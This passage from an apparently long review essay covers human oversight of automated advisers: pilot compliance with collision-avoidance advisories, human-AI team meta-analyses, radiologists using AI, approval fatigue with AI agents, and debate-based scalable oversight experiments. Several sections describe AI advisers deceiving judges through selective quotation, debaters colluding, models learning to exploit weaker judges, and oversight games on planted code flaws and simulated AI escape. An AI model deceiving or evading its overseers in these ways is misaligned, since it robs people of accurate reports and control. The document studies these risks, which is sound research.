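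Adding a second crew member didn't help either, which suggests that adding another approver may not make approval safer. However, Skitka had given the co-pilots 75 multiplication problems to do as well as watching the display. A colleague whose only job was to look for the aid's mistakes might have caught more of them.

Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested pilots trained on aircraft with electronic displays and found that imposing accountability on them did not significantly change their performance. Pilots who felt accountable of their own accord, however, double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors. Feeling accountable may make pilots check more, or careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable.

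### Pilots and resolution advisories

With a collision avoidance system, the usual mistake is the opposite one of overriding the advice, because following the system's resolution advisory is generally the safest thing a pilot can do. The advisory also takes priority over an air traffic controller's instructions. *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories* (Pritchett and Fleming, 2013) reports experiments with airline pilots on this system, the Traffic alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS). The pilots flew a simulator in a busy stream of arrivals at Dallas-Fort Worth, under a controller's direction, and the researchers urged them to use their best judgement.

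On average, the pilots complied for 96.6 per cent of the time an advisory was in force, but they complied fully in only 68 per cent of the runs. If those runs count as 100 per cent, average compliance in the remaining runs must have been about 89 per cent, which is a lapse of nearly three seconds in a 25-second advisory. Whether such a lapse matters depends on when it occurs and how close the other aircraft is, and an average over all runs doesn't include that information.

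Pritchett and Fleming tried three ways of improving compliance. Changes to the traffic display had no significant effect, but a training programme was effective. *Training pilots for collision avoidance within a realistic operating context* describes training in which pilots practised with conflicting information from the collision avoidance system and the controller. The training increased their compliance in those conflicts. Practising such conflicts seems more likely to improve compliance than another instruction to obey the system.

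The last of the three was to let the autopilot carry out the advisory unless the pilot disconnected it. This raised the number of runs with full compliance but greatly reduced the percentage of compliance for a crossing climb, in which the aircraft must climb through the other aircraft's altitude. In *Can we automate compliance to Collision Avoidance resolution advisories?* (Pritchett, 2014), pilots let the automation fly the manoeuvre in 83 per cent of runs. They generally disconnected it when the advisory was confusing and the controller was telling them to do something else.

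The automation therefore helped least in the situations where pilots needed it most. *Attempting to automate compliance to aircraft collision avoidance advisories* (2016) reports that pilots disengaged it in some of the same situations in which earlier pilots had failed to comply by hand. Even with automatic execution, pilots in those situations still had the final say and still had reasons to doubt the advisory. The automation also created a new problem, because pilots had trouble afterwards remembering which autopilot settings they had been using and what speed or altitude the controller had assigned. A system that takes control for half a minute needs to give pilots this information when it returns control.

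### Whether two advisers are better than one

The experiments on pilots and students test whether a person uses a particular aid well. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) asked more generally whether a person and an AI together outperform the better of the two alone. They combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In more than 95 per cent of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's advice.

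Differences were measured with Hedges' *g*, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual results. If performance follows a bell curve, a *g* of 0.64, for example, means the average person with AI does better than about 74 per cent of people without it.

| Comparison | *g* | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Person with AI against person alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Person with AI against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
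| – where the person is better alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| – where the AI is better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| – tasks with a fixed set of options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| – tasks that create something, such as text | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

AI usually helped people, but the combination usually did worse than the better of the two alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. They cite experiments by Cabrera and colleagues in which the AI was right 73 per cent of the time on two tasks. People classified 81 per cent of bird photographs correctly alone and 90 per cent with the AI. With fake hotel reviews, they managed 55 per cent alone and 69 per cent with the AI, which was still below the AI's own 73 per cent.

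There was room for improvement in both tasks. If the person's errors were independent of the AI's, at least one of them would have been right on about 95 per cent of the bird photographs and 88 per cent of the reviews. Somebody who always knew which of the two to believe would have easily beaten the AI, even on the reviews. The people judging reviews had the final say, but couldn't tell when to trust the AI and when to trust themselves.

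Average accuracy also does not show which decisions people changed. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) draws on seven clinical studies in which clinicians recorded their own diagnosis, saw the AI's, and then made a final decision. This design lets researchers count separately how often the advice corrected a mistake and how often it led a clinician to abandon a correct diagnosis.

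The AI systems in the meta-analysis are at least three years old, and far more capable ones have replaced them, so the averages shouldn't be read as estimates for current systems. Results also varied widely among the old systems. The pattern by relative skill is more useful. If it still holds, then as AI overtakes people at more tasks, giving a person the final say will more often lower accuracy on those tasks. Accuracy alone wouldn't settle who should have the final say, because Vaccaro and colleagues note that law, ethics or safety can rule out full automation.

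They suggest giving the AI only the parts of a task at which it is clearly better. Only three of the experiments tried assigning separate subtasks in advance. Their average gain was 0.22, but the interval, from −0.42 to 0.87, is too wide to show whether the approach works.

### Radiologists with information of their own

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, studied professional radiologists reading chest X-rays. In some cases the radiologists received an AI's predictions, and in some they received contextual information that the AI did not have, such as the patient's clinical history. The contextual information improved the radiologists' performance on average, but the AI's predictions did not. The paper's August 2026 revision reports the same result.

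Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of what they had seen themselves.

Suppose a radiologist starts with even odds of disease, and a shadow on the X-ray raises them to 4 to 1. The AI also reports 4 to 1. If its evidence is independent of hers, the combined odds are 16 to 1, a probability of 94 per cent. But if the AI is reacting to the same shadow, she has learned nothing from it, and the probability is still 80 per cent.

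In another case, she again sees evidence of 4 to 1 in favour of disease, but the AI has independent evidence of 16 to 1 against it. The probability of disease should fall to 20 per cent. If she treats the AI's evidence as only 4 to 1, it falls only to 50 per cent. In both examples her final estimate stays too close to her own first reading.

The radiologists did not correctly combine the AI's observations with their own, which is a problem for the more optimistic game models. In Garber and colleagues' game, an AI that can pass on everything it sees can leave every decision to its supervisor without making decisions worse, assuming she combines its observation correctly with her own. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, it is usually best to give a case either to a radiologist or to the AI, and rarely to a radiologist with AI assistance. A hospital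 would still need a way to sort the cases, ideally one that doesn't rely on the same radiologist.

People differ in ways the average does not show. In *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, Martin (2026) reanalysed data on 227 radiologists and 324 patient cases from the same research, using the judgement of five experts as the standard. The radiologists were right 90.09 per cent of the time without AI and 90.61 per cent with it, a reduction of about one error in twenty. In part of the comparison, radiologists also saw the same X-rays a second time, which could account for some of the gain.

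Martin found that less accurate radiologists gained more from the AI because they had more room to improve. Among radiologists of similar accuracy, those with better *calibration*, whose average confidence was closer to their success rate, gained more. For instance, a radiologist who is right 90 per cent of the time and 91 per cent confident is better calibrated than one who is equally accurate but 99 per cent confident.

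A radiologist one standard deviation better calibrated than average gained only about half a percentage point more, and this association weakened in several of Martin's checks. Because it is only an association, training radiologists to judge their own accuracy might not produce the same gain. But it fits Vaccaro and colleagues' explanation that someone with the final say needs to know when she is likely to be wrong as well as when the AI is.

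### Explanations, confidence scores and feedback

Designers often try to help people make that judgement by showing the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer. In Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis, neither significantly affected how well people and AI performed together. They suggested that researchers focus less on both and more on how to divide the work between people and AI.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, think that conclusion came too early. They re-examined the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis and found that the typical study was a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on whether the final answer was right. Participants could therefore read the AI's explanations without learning whether good explanations went with good answers.

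Only ten of the 74 papers included conditions with feedback. When people had explanations but no feedback, the person and the system together did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.31, interval −0.48 to −0.11). When people had both explanations and feedback, the estimate was +0.30, but the interval included zero (−0.18 to 0.48). Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

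This is a promising lead, but none of the studies randomly assigned people to receive feedback or not, so the experiments with feedback may have differed from the rest in other ways. The direction of the effects did stay the same when Berger and colleagues controlled for each of the characteristics that Vaccaro's team had recorded. In three studies with data on individual cases, participants learned to agree with a better-performing AI only when they had informative signals.

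Feedback is also hardest to provide where supervisors most need it. The office at the pumping station can learn the next day whether a pressure forecast was right, but if it refuses to open a valve, it may never learn what would have happened if the valve had been opened.

### Supervising AI agents

Supervising an AI agent is harder than reading one X-ray with one prediction beside it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe how an agent carries out a long series of steps, stopping occasionally to ask for permission. The user must pursue her own goal while checking the agent's plan, choice of tools and results, which it produces faster than she can read them. After many requests, people stop paying close attention to what they approve, which is known as *approval fatigue*.

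Mitchell and colleagues cite research on experienced software developers who supervised coding agents. The developers assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. Both shortcuts save time and usually work, like waiting for Skitka's aid to announce an event. But Skitka's students could check the aid against gauges that were always right, while a coding agent may have written both the plan and the tests that its supervisor relies on.

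Their paper argues for a position and reports no new experiment. It recommends that developers add friction at important points to make supervisors stop and think, and that organisations train people to recognise fatigue and rotate them through the job. Skitka's results are a reason to test such measures before relying on them. The word "Verify" beside every recommendation, a mild form of friction, had no effect, and training reduced only one kind of error.

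Another weakness of a forced delay before each approval is that it would give the supervisor time but no evidence. In Tessier and Dehais's robot experiment, the interruption that worked replaced the camera view for four seconds with the fact the operators had missed. Such an interruption is harder to design for someone supervising an agent, because the designer has to know in advance which fact the supervisor will need.

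Mitchell and colleagues also argue that prolonged use of AI weakens the skills people need to supervise it. If so, an hour-long experiment with newcomers will overestimate how well they would supervise the same agent a year later.

### What a short session leaves out

To measure how people respond to failures in a short session, researchers have to give them a worse adviser than the one they would meet at work. If an adviser is wrong once in a thousand cases, 97 per cent of people who work through 30 cases with it will never see it fail. The students in Skitka's experiment met a failure about every five and a half minutes for a little over an hour, while the supervisor of a reliable system may wait months for one. An hour also leaves little time for the boredom that Fitts and colleagues warned about in 1951 to set in.

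The stakes are different too. The students took part for course credit, and the radiologists in Martin's data read old X-rays, so no patient's treatment depended on them. The evidence from pilots gives little support to the idea that people take more care when lives are at risk. In radar data from real flights, Drozdowski and Michalski, in *What's Going On Up There?*, classified only 38 per cent of resolution advisories as followed. Their measure differs from the one in the simulator, so the gap between 68 and 38 per cent does not show the effect of real stakes.

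A single session also cannot show how deference changes as people get used to a system. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists whose hospital system had introduced an AI that detects blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30 per cent of the clots it flagged at first and 12 per cent by the second year.

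## Experiments in which the supervisor cannot see the evidence

Researchers who study *scalable oversight*, the problem of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, have run experiments that give the evidence to advisers and withhold it from the person who decides. Like the office that supervises a pumping station, that person must rely on what others report. Radiologists, by contrast, can study an X-ray for themselves, and Skitka's students could read the gauges.

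### A story that only the advisers can read

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used questions about science-fiction stories. A person called the judge had to decide which of two answers was right without seeing the story. General knowledge was almost no help with fiction, so most judges started by giving each answer close to a 50% chance.

The advisers could read the whole story. They could write anything, true or false, and quote a limited number of lines. Software highlighted the genuine quotations, so the judge knew those words were in the story.

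In *consultancy*, the judge questions a single adviser. The researchers choose at random which answer the adviser must defend, so the adviser defends the wrong one half the time. In *debate*, two advisers defend opposite answers and can attack each other's claims. Michael and colleagues gave the single adviser twice as much space per round, so that the judge could receive the same amount of text in both formats.

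The judge chose when to stop and received a score of log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*, where *p* is the probability the judge gave to the right answer and *t* is the number of extra rounds the judge requested. A judge who said 50-50 at once would score −1.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) repeated the design with language models as advisers and both people and language models as judges. The table shows how often judges chose the right answer.

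| Advisers and judges | Judge alone | One adviser | Two advisers | Full text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael: people advising people | about 50% | 74% | 84% | about 92.5% |
| Michael: GPT-4 advising people | about 50% | 80% | 78% | about 92.5% |
| Khan: GPT-4-Turbo advising people | 60% | 78% | 88% | 89% |
| Khan: GPT-4-Turbo advising language models | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |

Some figures in the outer columns are estimates. Michael and colleagues did not test judges alone or with the full text. Their 50 per cent reflects the judges' starting probabilities, and their 92.5 per cent allows for questions that the debaters considered ambiguous or wrong. Khan and colleagues took the 89 per cent from an earlier study and expected it to be slightly low.

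The judge made the final decision in every condition, but that authority was much more useful in some conditions than in others. When language models were the judges, a single adviser closed only about 13 per cent of the accuracy gap between deciding without the story and deciding after reading it, while two opposed advisers closed about 60 per cent.

In Michael and colleagues' experiment, the average score was higher in debate (−0.89) than in consultancy (−1.24), although human debaters revealed only 3.5 per cent of the story on average and human consultants revealed 5.8 per cent. A larger amount of evidence therefore doesn't explain the advantage of debate. A judge who immediately said 50-50 would have beaten the average for human consultancy.

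GPT-4 was the exception, with no significant difference between one adviser and two. It quoted less than half as much per round as the human advisers and often repeated itself. It was also bad at deceiving judges, who were right 87 per cent of the time when it defended the wrong answer and 74 per cent when it defended the right one. Human consultants who defended the wrong answer deceived the judge 40 per cent of the time.

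### What a genuine quotation leaves out

One of the stories, "The Cool War", is about a Russian spy called Pashkov. The question was why he sold small arms to two Cubans. The right answer was that he wanted them as scapegoats for his own plans, and the wrong one was that he wanted them to cause trouble for the Americans.

In the consultancy, the adviser had to defend the wrong answer. The main evidence was a genuine line from the story, which Pashkov says to the Cubans just before the sale: "We favor any disturbance close to the United States." The judge suspected that something was missing and asked what an adviser on the other side would cite. The adviser mentioned the Cubans' later arrest but left out the lines that explain it. The judge then asked for the beginning and end of the story, but they didn't settle the matter. After eleven turns from the adviser, the judge gave the wrong answer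 a probability of 60 per cent, while noting that the adviser might be hiding evidence.

In the debate on the same question, one adviser quoted the same line as the consultant, and the other supplied what the consultant had left out. Pashkov takes an invoice from the Cubans' room and leaves it in a stolen car. After their arrest, the Cubans complain that they were "framed by a fat little Russian", and elsewhere Pashkov calls himself short and fat. The judge gave the wrong answer a 70 per cent probability after the first round but was 99 per cent sure of the right one after the third.

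Michael and colleagues picked these transcripts to show the contrast, so the pair illustrates how selective quotation works, not how often it succeeds. The highlighting proved that Pashkov spoke the line, but not that the rest of the story supported the adviser's interpretation. A pumping station could similarly mislead its office by sending a true reading of low pressure without the reading from beyond the valve.

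When judges had a single adviser, the most common reason for error was that they failed to get the key evidence from a dishonest one. This happened in 52 per cent of the mistaken single-adviser cases that Michael and colleagues examined, and in 74 per cent of those that Khan and colleagues examined. Asking questions often doesn't solve the problem, because an honest adviser with no contrary evidence and a dishonest one hiding it give the same reply.

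Verifiable quotations still help the judge. When Khan and colleagues removed the quotations and left only the arguments, language models judged less accurately under both arrangements. The models judged most accurately with the quotations alone, so the advisers' arguments helped the wrong side more than the right one, at least with those judges. The supervisor in these experiments can verify each part of a report but not how the parts were selected, whereas in the economists' models of strategic advice she can't verify any of it.

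Adding judges is a poor substitute for showing them the missing text. A majority vote over a language model's repeated judgements raised accuracy by about 4 percentage points in debate and slightly lowered it in consultancy. Pooling votes from different people helped in both, but debate remained more accurate.

Debate can fail because it relies on an adviser to find the missing lines. In 46 per cent of the debates that judges got wrong in Michael and colleagues' experiment, and 67 per cent in Khan and colleagues', the adviser with the right answer had made poor use of the available evidence. Judges could also stop too soon. A quarter of their mistakes in Michael and colleagues' debates came after a single round, before either side had answered the other.

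### When the supervisor can see everything but understands less

A supervisor may have all the evidence and still be unable to judge it. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tried to separate this difficulty from that of missing evidence. They compared three tasks in which the judge could not see an article with six in which nothing was hidden, including mathematics, logic and science questions. The advisers were copies of Gemini Pro 1.5, and most of the judges were weaker language models.

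On the hidden-article tasks, debate beat both consultancy and an unaided judge, except with the weakest judge. But every judge did best by reading the article. So when the office can receive the whole record and has time to read it, sending the record is better than arranging a debate about it.

Debate also beat consultancy on the tasks where nothing was hidden from the judge, but it gave weaker judges little or no advantage over answering alone. When the judge was the same model as the debaters, debate lowered its accuracy on the text-only tasks. Much of the benefit in the earlier experiments may therefore have come from retrieving hidden passages rather than better reasoning about them.

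Later experiments with stronger models also gave mixed results. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had a model propose a solution to a programming or logic problem and a critic agree or disagree with it. The judge, a weaker model, saw the problem and the solution. On a 100-point score that balances the two kinds of error, adding the critic raised the judge's result by 14 to 16 points in three pairings of models and made no significant difference in the other two.

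In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did less checking of its own after receiving a critique. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern makes sense, because a critic with no useful information that the judge lacks can only offer another opinion. A single critique gave most of the benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable.

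Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested people who already had a view on little-known developments in science and technology. About half the participants began with the wrong general belief. Their accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent after a debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite claims, but participants' accuracy did not improve after a consultation with one adviser (51.3 per cent before, 48.8 after).

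The gain from debate is smaller than it looks. That group started below 50 per cent, so random guessing would have raised its accuracy by almost 9 points. Debate raised accuracy by more than that, but it remained far below the 84 and 88 per cent in the hidden-story experiments, where judges had few prior beliefs and could rely on verified quotations.

Weaker AI judges didn't benefit consistently. When the judges weren't instructed to hold a particular belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 79.0 per cent, although the fall was not statistically significant. A company therefore can't assume that debate will help an AI judge just because it helps people.

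### What happens as the gap in ability widens

A supervisor with only one adviser can make worse decisions when that adviser is more capable. Khan and colleagues generated up to 32 versions of each argument and kept the one that another model rated most persuasive. As this selection made single advisers more persuasive, judges became less accurate. In debates, where two advisers defend opposing answers, judges became more accurate because the advisers improved more at defending the right answer than the wrong one. Kenton and colleagues tested debate on a wider range of tasks and also found that more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate, but the effect was much smaller.

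Those experiments made the advisers more persuasive without training them to win. According to Carro and colleagues, a 2026 experiment by Wells and others did train models through debate before a weaker AI judge. The models became more accurate at mathematical reasoning but also learned to exploit the judge's mistakes.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to estimate how fast supervision deteriorates. They had weaker and stronger models play against each other as overseer and opponent, and gave each model Elo ratings, the system used in chess. If the overseer has a rating of *G* in a game and its opponent has *H*, the overseer's chance of winning is

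1/(1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400)).

An overseer rated 400 points below its opponent in that game would win about 9 per cent of the time. General ability doesn't translate directly into skill at oversight, so Engels and colleagues fitted separate curves for the two roles in each game.

They then considered a chain in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which oversees a stronger one still. Every step has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply. Three steps with an 80 per cent chance each give only 51 per cent overall. For a gap of 400 points in general ability, Engels and colleagues estimated these chances of success:

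| Game | Overseer's task | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the right side | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the hidden enemy in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a deliberate flaw in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a simulated AI from escaping | 9.4% |

All four estimates fall further when the overseen system is stronger. The debate estimate is the highest, but a judge who guesses between two answers would be right in half of all single debates. Engels and colleagues also assumed that the two debaters would oppose each other, but advanced systems might cooperate to deceive the judge.

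The estimates come from games played by models much weaker than today's, so the percentages are a poor forecast. The difference between games is more useful. In debate, judges improved with general ability, while debaters hardly did. In the programming game, general ability helped the model that planted the flaw more than the one that looked for it. More capable models produced working flaws more often, but didn't hide them any better.

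### From the experiment to a real supervisor

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person who has to accept or reject one AI system's answer is in the position of a consultancy judge. One difference is that the consultant must defend a wrong answer half the time, which no ordinary assistant does. Elasky and colleagues object that this rule makes consultancy artificially weak. *Confirmation bias* (2025) instead used *open consultancy* with human participants, letting the adviser choose its own side.

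Kenton and colleagues also tested this version. On the hidden-article tasks, the adviser chose the right answer 88 per cent of the time. But across the tasks, judges were about as likely to believe the adviser when it was wrong as when it was right.

Suppose an adviser makes 100 proposals, of which 88 are right, and the supervisor accepts nine in ten of both the right and the wrong ones. She accepts about 79 right proposals and 11 wrong ones, so the accepted proposals are still 88 per cent right. She has the formal authority, but accepting 90 proposals at random would work just as well on average.

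Kenton and colleagues' judges caught many more of the wrong answers when an opponent argued against each proposal, but they also rejected more of the right ones. Suppose the supervisor in the example now accepts 80 per cent of the right proposals and 40 per cent of the wrong ones. She accepts about 5 wrong proposals instead of 11 but rejects about 18 right ones instead of 9, so her overall accuracy falls from 80 to 78 per cent. Kenton and colleagues also found lower overall accuracy with an opponent on the hidden-article tasks. Adding an opponent is worthwhile in this example only if accepting a wrong proposal does at least about 1.5 times as much harm as rejecting a right one, as it probably does when the proposal is to open a valve onto a cracked pipe.

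The opponent also needs access to the facts that the first adviser might leave out. Two copies of the pumping station's controller could argue about every gauge, but neither would have information about the repair crew in the valve chamber. If the debate allowed only the answers "open" and "shut", the judge might never hear that slowing the pumps was better than either.

Khan and colleagues used a tool that checked each quotation against the complete story, which the advisers couldn't alter. They warn that without it, a debater could invent a different story in which the wrong answer is right. An AI agent that writes its own log could do much the same, because verifying a quotation from the log would prove only that the agent had written those words.

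A supervisor at work usually doesn't have the correct answers to check decisions against. She could try the same procedure on old cases whose outcomes are now known, withholding the outcomes from the judge and the advisers. That would give her an error rate for the kinds of case whose outcomes eventually become known, but not for those in which a selective report was never exposed.

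## Field data from deployed systems

Systems in everyday use leave records that no laboratory can produce, such as radar tracks, court files and software logs. These records show how often people went along with a system, but rarely who was right when the two disagreed, so researchers need another way to judge whether people use the final say well.

### Resolution advisories in European airspace

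A pilot who receives a resolution advisory has a few seconds to act on a calculation that nobody in the cockpit can check. The pilot still has the controls and may have information the system lacks, such as a clear view of the other aircraft.

In *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs* (2022), Michalski and Drozdowski of EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic management organisation, studied how pilots respond to advisories in practice. They used 12 months of radar recordings from the busiest part of European airspace, covering more than nine million flight hours. An aircraft's transponder reports each advisory to the ground, so they could compare the advisory with the aircraft's movements. Drozdowski and Michalski put the rate at one advisory every 6,567 flight hours, so a pilot who flies 800 hours a year would get one about every eight years.

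They examined 1,176 first advisories that lasted at least eight seconds, and could assess 1,032 of them. They sorted the responses into four categories according to the aircraft's vertical speed eight seconds after the advisory:

- *Followed* means that the aircraft had reached the required vertical speed.
- *Not followed* means that the response was too weak, or that there was none.
- *Opposite* means that the aircraft was moving in the wrong vertical direction.
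- *Excessive* means that it went beyond the required speed.

By this method, pilots followed 38 per cent of the advisories, and 34 per cent of the responses were opposite to the advisory. After the study's first edition, international federations of pilots and controllers repeated both figures in a joint warning, IFATCA's *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, and called the trend alarming.

The 34 per cent figure is misleading, though, because the method could count a response that meets the international standard as opposite. About two-thirds of the advisories told the pilot to level off, and the opposite responses were concentrated among these. On average, aircraft that received a level-off advisory were climbing or descending at more than 2,100 feet per minute. The standard allows a pilot five seconds to react and then assumes an acceleration of a quarter of gravity, which changes the vertical speed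 by about 480 feet per minute every second. A pilot who followed the standard exactly from a climb of 2,100 feet per minute would still be climbing at about 650 feet per minute eight seconds after the advisory, and would level off a second or two later.

Experts raised the same concern about the first edition, so Michalski and Drozdowski added a second method. It allows for the reaction time, the limit on acceleration and the aircraft's initial vertical speed. A response counts as opposite only if the pilot changed the vertical speed in the wrong direction. The table compares the two methods. The percentages at 12 seconds cover only advisories still in force.

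| Response | First method, 8 s | First method, 12 s | Second method, 8 s | Second method, 12 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed | 38% | 55% | 55% | 54% |
| Too weak | 24% | 17% | 31% | 28% |
| None | (counted as too weak) | (counted as too weak) | 9% | 6% |
| Opposite | 34% | 17% | 1% | 1% |
| Excessive | 5% | 11% | 4% | 11% |

Under the second method, opposite responses to level-off advisories almost disappear. In an earlier magazine article, Drozdowski and Michalski had explained such responses as pilots increasing their vertical speed when they should have reduced it. The later analysis suggests that most of these pilots did reduce it, but too late. The 2022 report acknowledges that the first method may count too many responses as opposite, and leaves the choice between the methods to a future study using data recorded on board.

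Under both methods, pilots responded poorly to advisories to climb or descend, following no more than about a third of them however long the researchers waited. Pilots in level flight did worst. Under the second method, only 2 of 22 followed an advisory to climb and none of 16 followed one to descend, and most of these pilots made no measurable response. Pilots already moving in the right direction did better. Pilots who had not responded to a climb advisory after eight seconds did not start to follow it in the next four, so the extra time helped only those who had already begun to respond.

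The study has other limits. The radar updated about every four seconds, so the exact time of each advisory is uncertain, and the altitudes and vertical speeds are estimates from the tracking software. The researchers did not investigate why pilots failed to comply. They also had too few close encounters to measure the effect of noncompliance on safety. In the 20 closest encounters with a climb advisory, the two pilots who followed it passed the other aircraft with an average vertical gap of 625 feet, compared with 297 feet for the 17 who did not respond. In one encounter the gap was 24 feet.

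Over 14 days, 0.6 per cent of airline flights spent at least five minutes at higher altitudes in a mode that shows nearby traffic but never issues a resolution advisory. Pilots in this mode could not judge from the absence of an advisory whether a collision was likely. Michalski and Drozdowski believe that most of these crews had selected the wrong mode, a mistake that is easy to miss because the display still shows other aircraft.

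### What pilots report

Pilots' own accounts suggest much better compliance than radar data do. EUROCONTROL's *TCAS RA not Followed* (2017) includes a survey of 3,800 pilots, of whom 1,387 had received a resolution advisory in the previous five years. About 15 per cent of those 1,387 reported not following one. EUROCONTROL estimated that pilots fail to follow around 11 per cent of advisories.

The table compares this estimate with others. The first three come from data that EUROCONTROL reviewed before the survey. IATA is the airlines' trade association. The American study is *A Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to TCAS Resolution Advisories* (Londner and Moss, 2017).

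| Source | How it identified failures | Not followed |
|---|---|---|
| IATA, Europe | Keyword search in databases | 1% |
| IATA, worldwide | Keyword search in databases | 4% |
| European data from 2011 | Wrong vertical speed, no reaction or opposite reaction | 35% |
| Pilot survey | Pilots' own reports | about 11% |
| Londner and Moss | Radar, climb and descend advisories only | 44% |
| Michalski and Drozdowski, second method | Radar, all types that could be assessed | 45% |

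Much of the spread comes from what each source counts as a failure. A keyword search finds only events described in the expected words. A pilot who responded a little slowly may sincerely report having followed the advisory, while the radar study would record a weak response. If weak responses counted as compliance, the radar study's failure rate would fall from 45 to about 14 per cent, which is close to the survey's estimate. Pilots may also forget or leave out their mistakes, but the definitions alone could explain most of the gap.

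Londner and Moss used a looser test than the European study. They analysed 80,955 encounters near large American airports and counted a pilot as complying if the aircraft reached 400 feet per minute in the right direction within 15 seconds, although the advisories specified 1,500. Pilots complied in 56 per cent of the encounters, or 62 per cent excluding approaches to parallel runways. In the European data, counting weak responses as well as full ones gives about 70 per cent for climb and descend advisories, so the two sets of radar data look closer when the definitions are similar.

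On parallel approaches, American pilots complied with advisories only 45 per cent of the time. When the advisory also told them to reverse their vertical direction, compliance fell to 7 per cent. Two aircraft landing side by side are meant to be close together, and the pilots often have each other in sight. A climb would also force them to abandon the landing. American rules let a pilot disregard an advisory after definitely seeing the aircraft that caused it and ensuring safe separation. Many of these refusals were probably good uses of information that the pilots had and the system lacked.

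Sight of the other aircraft was also the most common reason for not following an advisory in the European survey, accounting for 45 per cent of 131 answers. The advisory ending too soon accounted for 15 per cent, and the ground being too close for 11 per cent. Contradictory instructions from a controller accounted for less than 4 per cent, and distrust of the system for less than 5 per cent. EUROCONTROL judged that about 38 per cent of the failures to follow an advisory might have been legitimate. It excluded those based on sight, because international guidance tells pilots to follow an advisory unless doing so would endanger the aircraft.

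The guidance is strict because a pilot can easily see one aircraft while the advisory concerns another, and a mistaken sighting feels the same as a correct one. The aircraft in the advisory may also change course. EUROCONTROL describes a crew who continued their descent because they could see a light aircraft, which then turned and descended towards them.

Seeing the other aircraft can't explain all the failures. It should matter most at low altitude, and in the survey 46 per cent of the advisories that pilots did not follow came below 3,000 feet, compared with 13 per cent of those they followed. But Michalski and Drozdowski also found many weak and missing responses at high altitude, where pilots are less likely to see the other aircraft in time. Pilots may remember choosing to refuse an advisory better than they remember responding late.

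Average compliance also overstates safety. Londner and Moss simulated nearly four million dangerous encounters. They first gave every pilot who received a climb or descend advisory the same average chance of responding, and then a chance that depended on the encounter. The estimated collision risk was higher in the second case because pilots were less likely to respond in the encounters where a response mattered most.

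### Letting the autopilot respond

Airbus developed an autopilot function that flies TCAS advisories. The crew monitor the manoeuvre and inform the controller, according to Airbus' *Preventing mid air collisions with smart automation* (2023). *Autopilot/Flight Director (AP/FD) TCAS capability* reports that the manoeuvre starts within three to five seconds, and that when the advisory ends, the function guides the aircraft to the altitude the crew had selected. On aircraft without the function, IATA guidance tells pilots to disengage the autopilot and fly the advisory by hand.

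The function moves the response from level 5 to level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, so the aircraft follows the advisory even if the pilot is distracted or hesitates, and the pilot must act deliberately to refuse it. This should remove most of the weak, late and missing responses, which together are far more common in the radar data than responses in the opposite direction. For this reason, SESAR's *SPR for automatic responses to ACAS RAs*, a specification from a European research programme, proposed extending the function to all aircraft with a collision avoidance system.

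Having the autopilot fly the advisory does less to stop pilots from refusing it because they believe they know better, since they can still disconnect the autopilot. Pilots did this in Pritchett's simulator when an advisory confused them. The federations of pilots and controllers therefore advise crews to leave the autopilot connected and watch the manoeuvre closely.

The European radar study doesn't show how well the function works, because Michalski and Drozdowski grouped the aircraft by type, not by whether they had the function. Under the second method, pilots of the Airbus A320 family followed 61 per cent of advisories and pilots of the Boeing 737-800 and 737-900 followed 54 per cent, but the researchers saw no clear difference between the two manufacturers.

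### Remote staff for driverless taxis

Unlike pilots, who sit in the aircraft they supervise, the staff who help driverless taxis may be hundreds of miles away. This puts them in much the same position as the office that supervises the pumping station. The car has the sensors, while the staff have a video feed and better judgement about unusual scenes.

At Waymo, the largest American operator, remote staff mainly advise. In *Fleet response* (2024), the company explains that when a car meets something ambiguous, such as an unusual lane closure, it can send a question to a human assistant. The assistant sees live images from the car's exterior cameras and can also view a 3D display of what the car has detected. The assistant may answer the question or suggest a path, but the car remains in control of the driving and can reject the suggestion.

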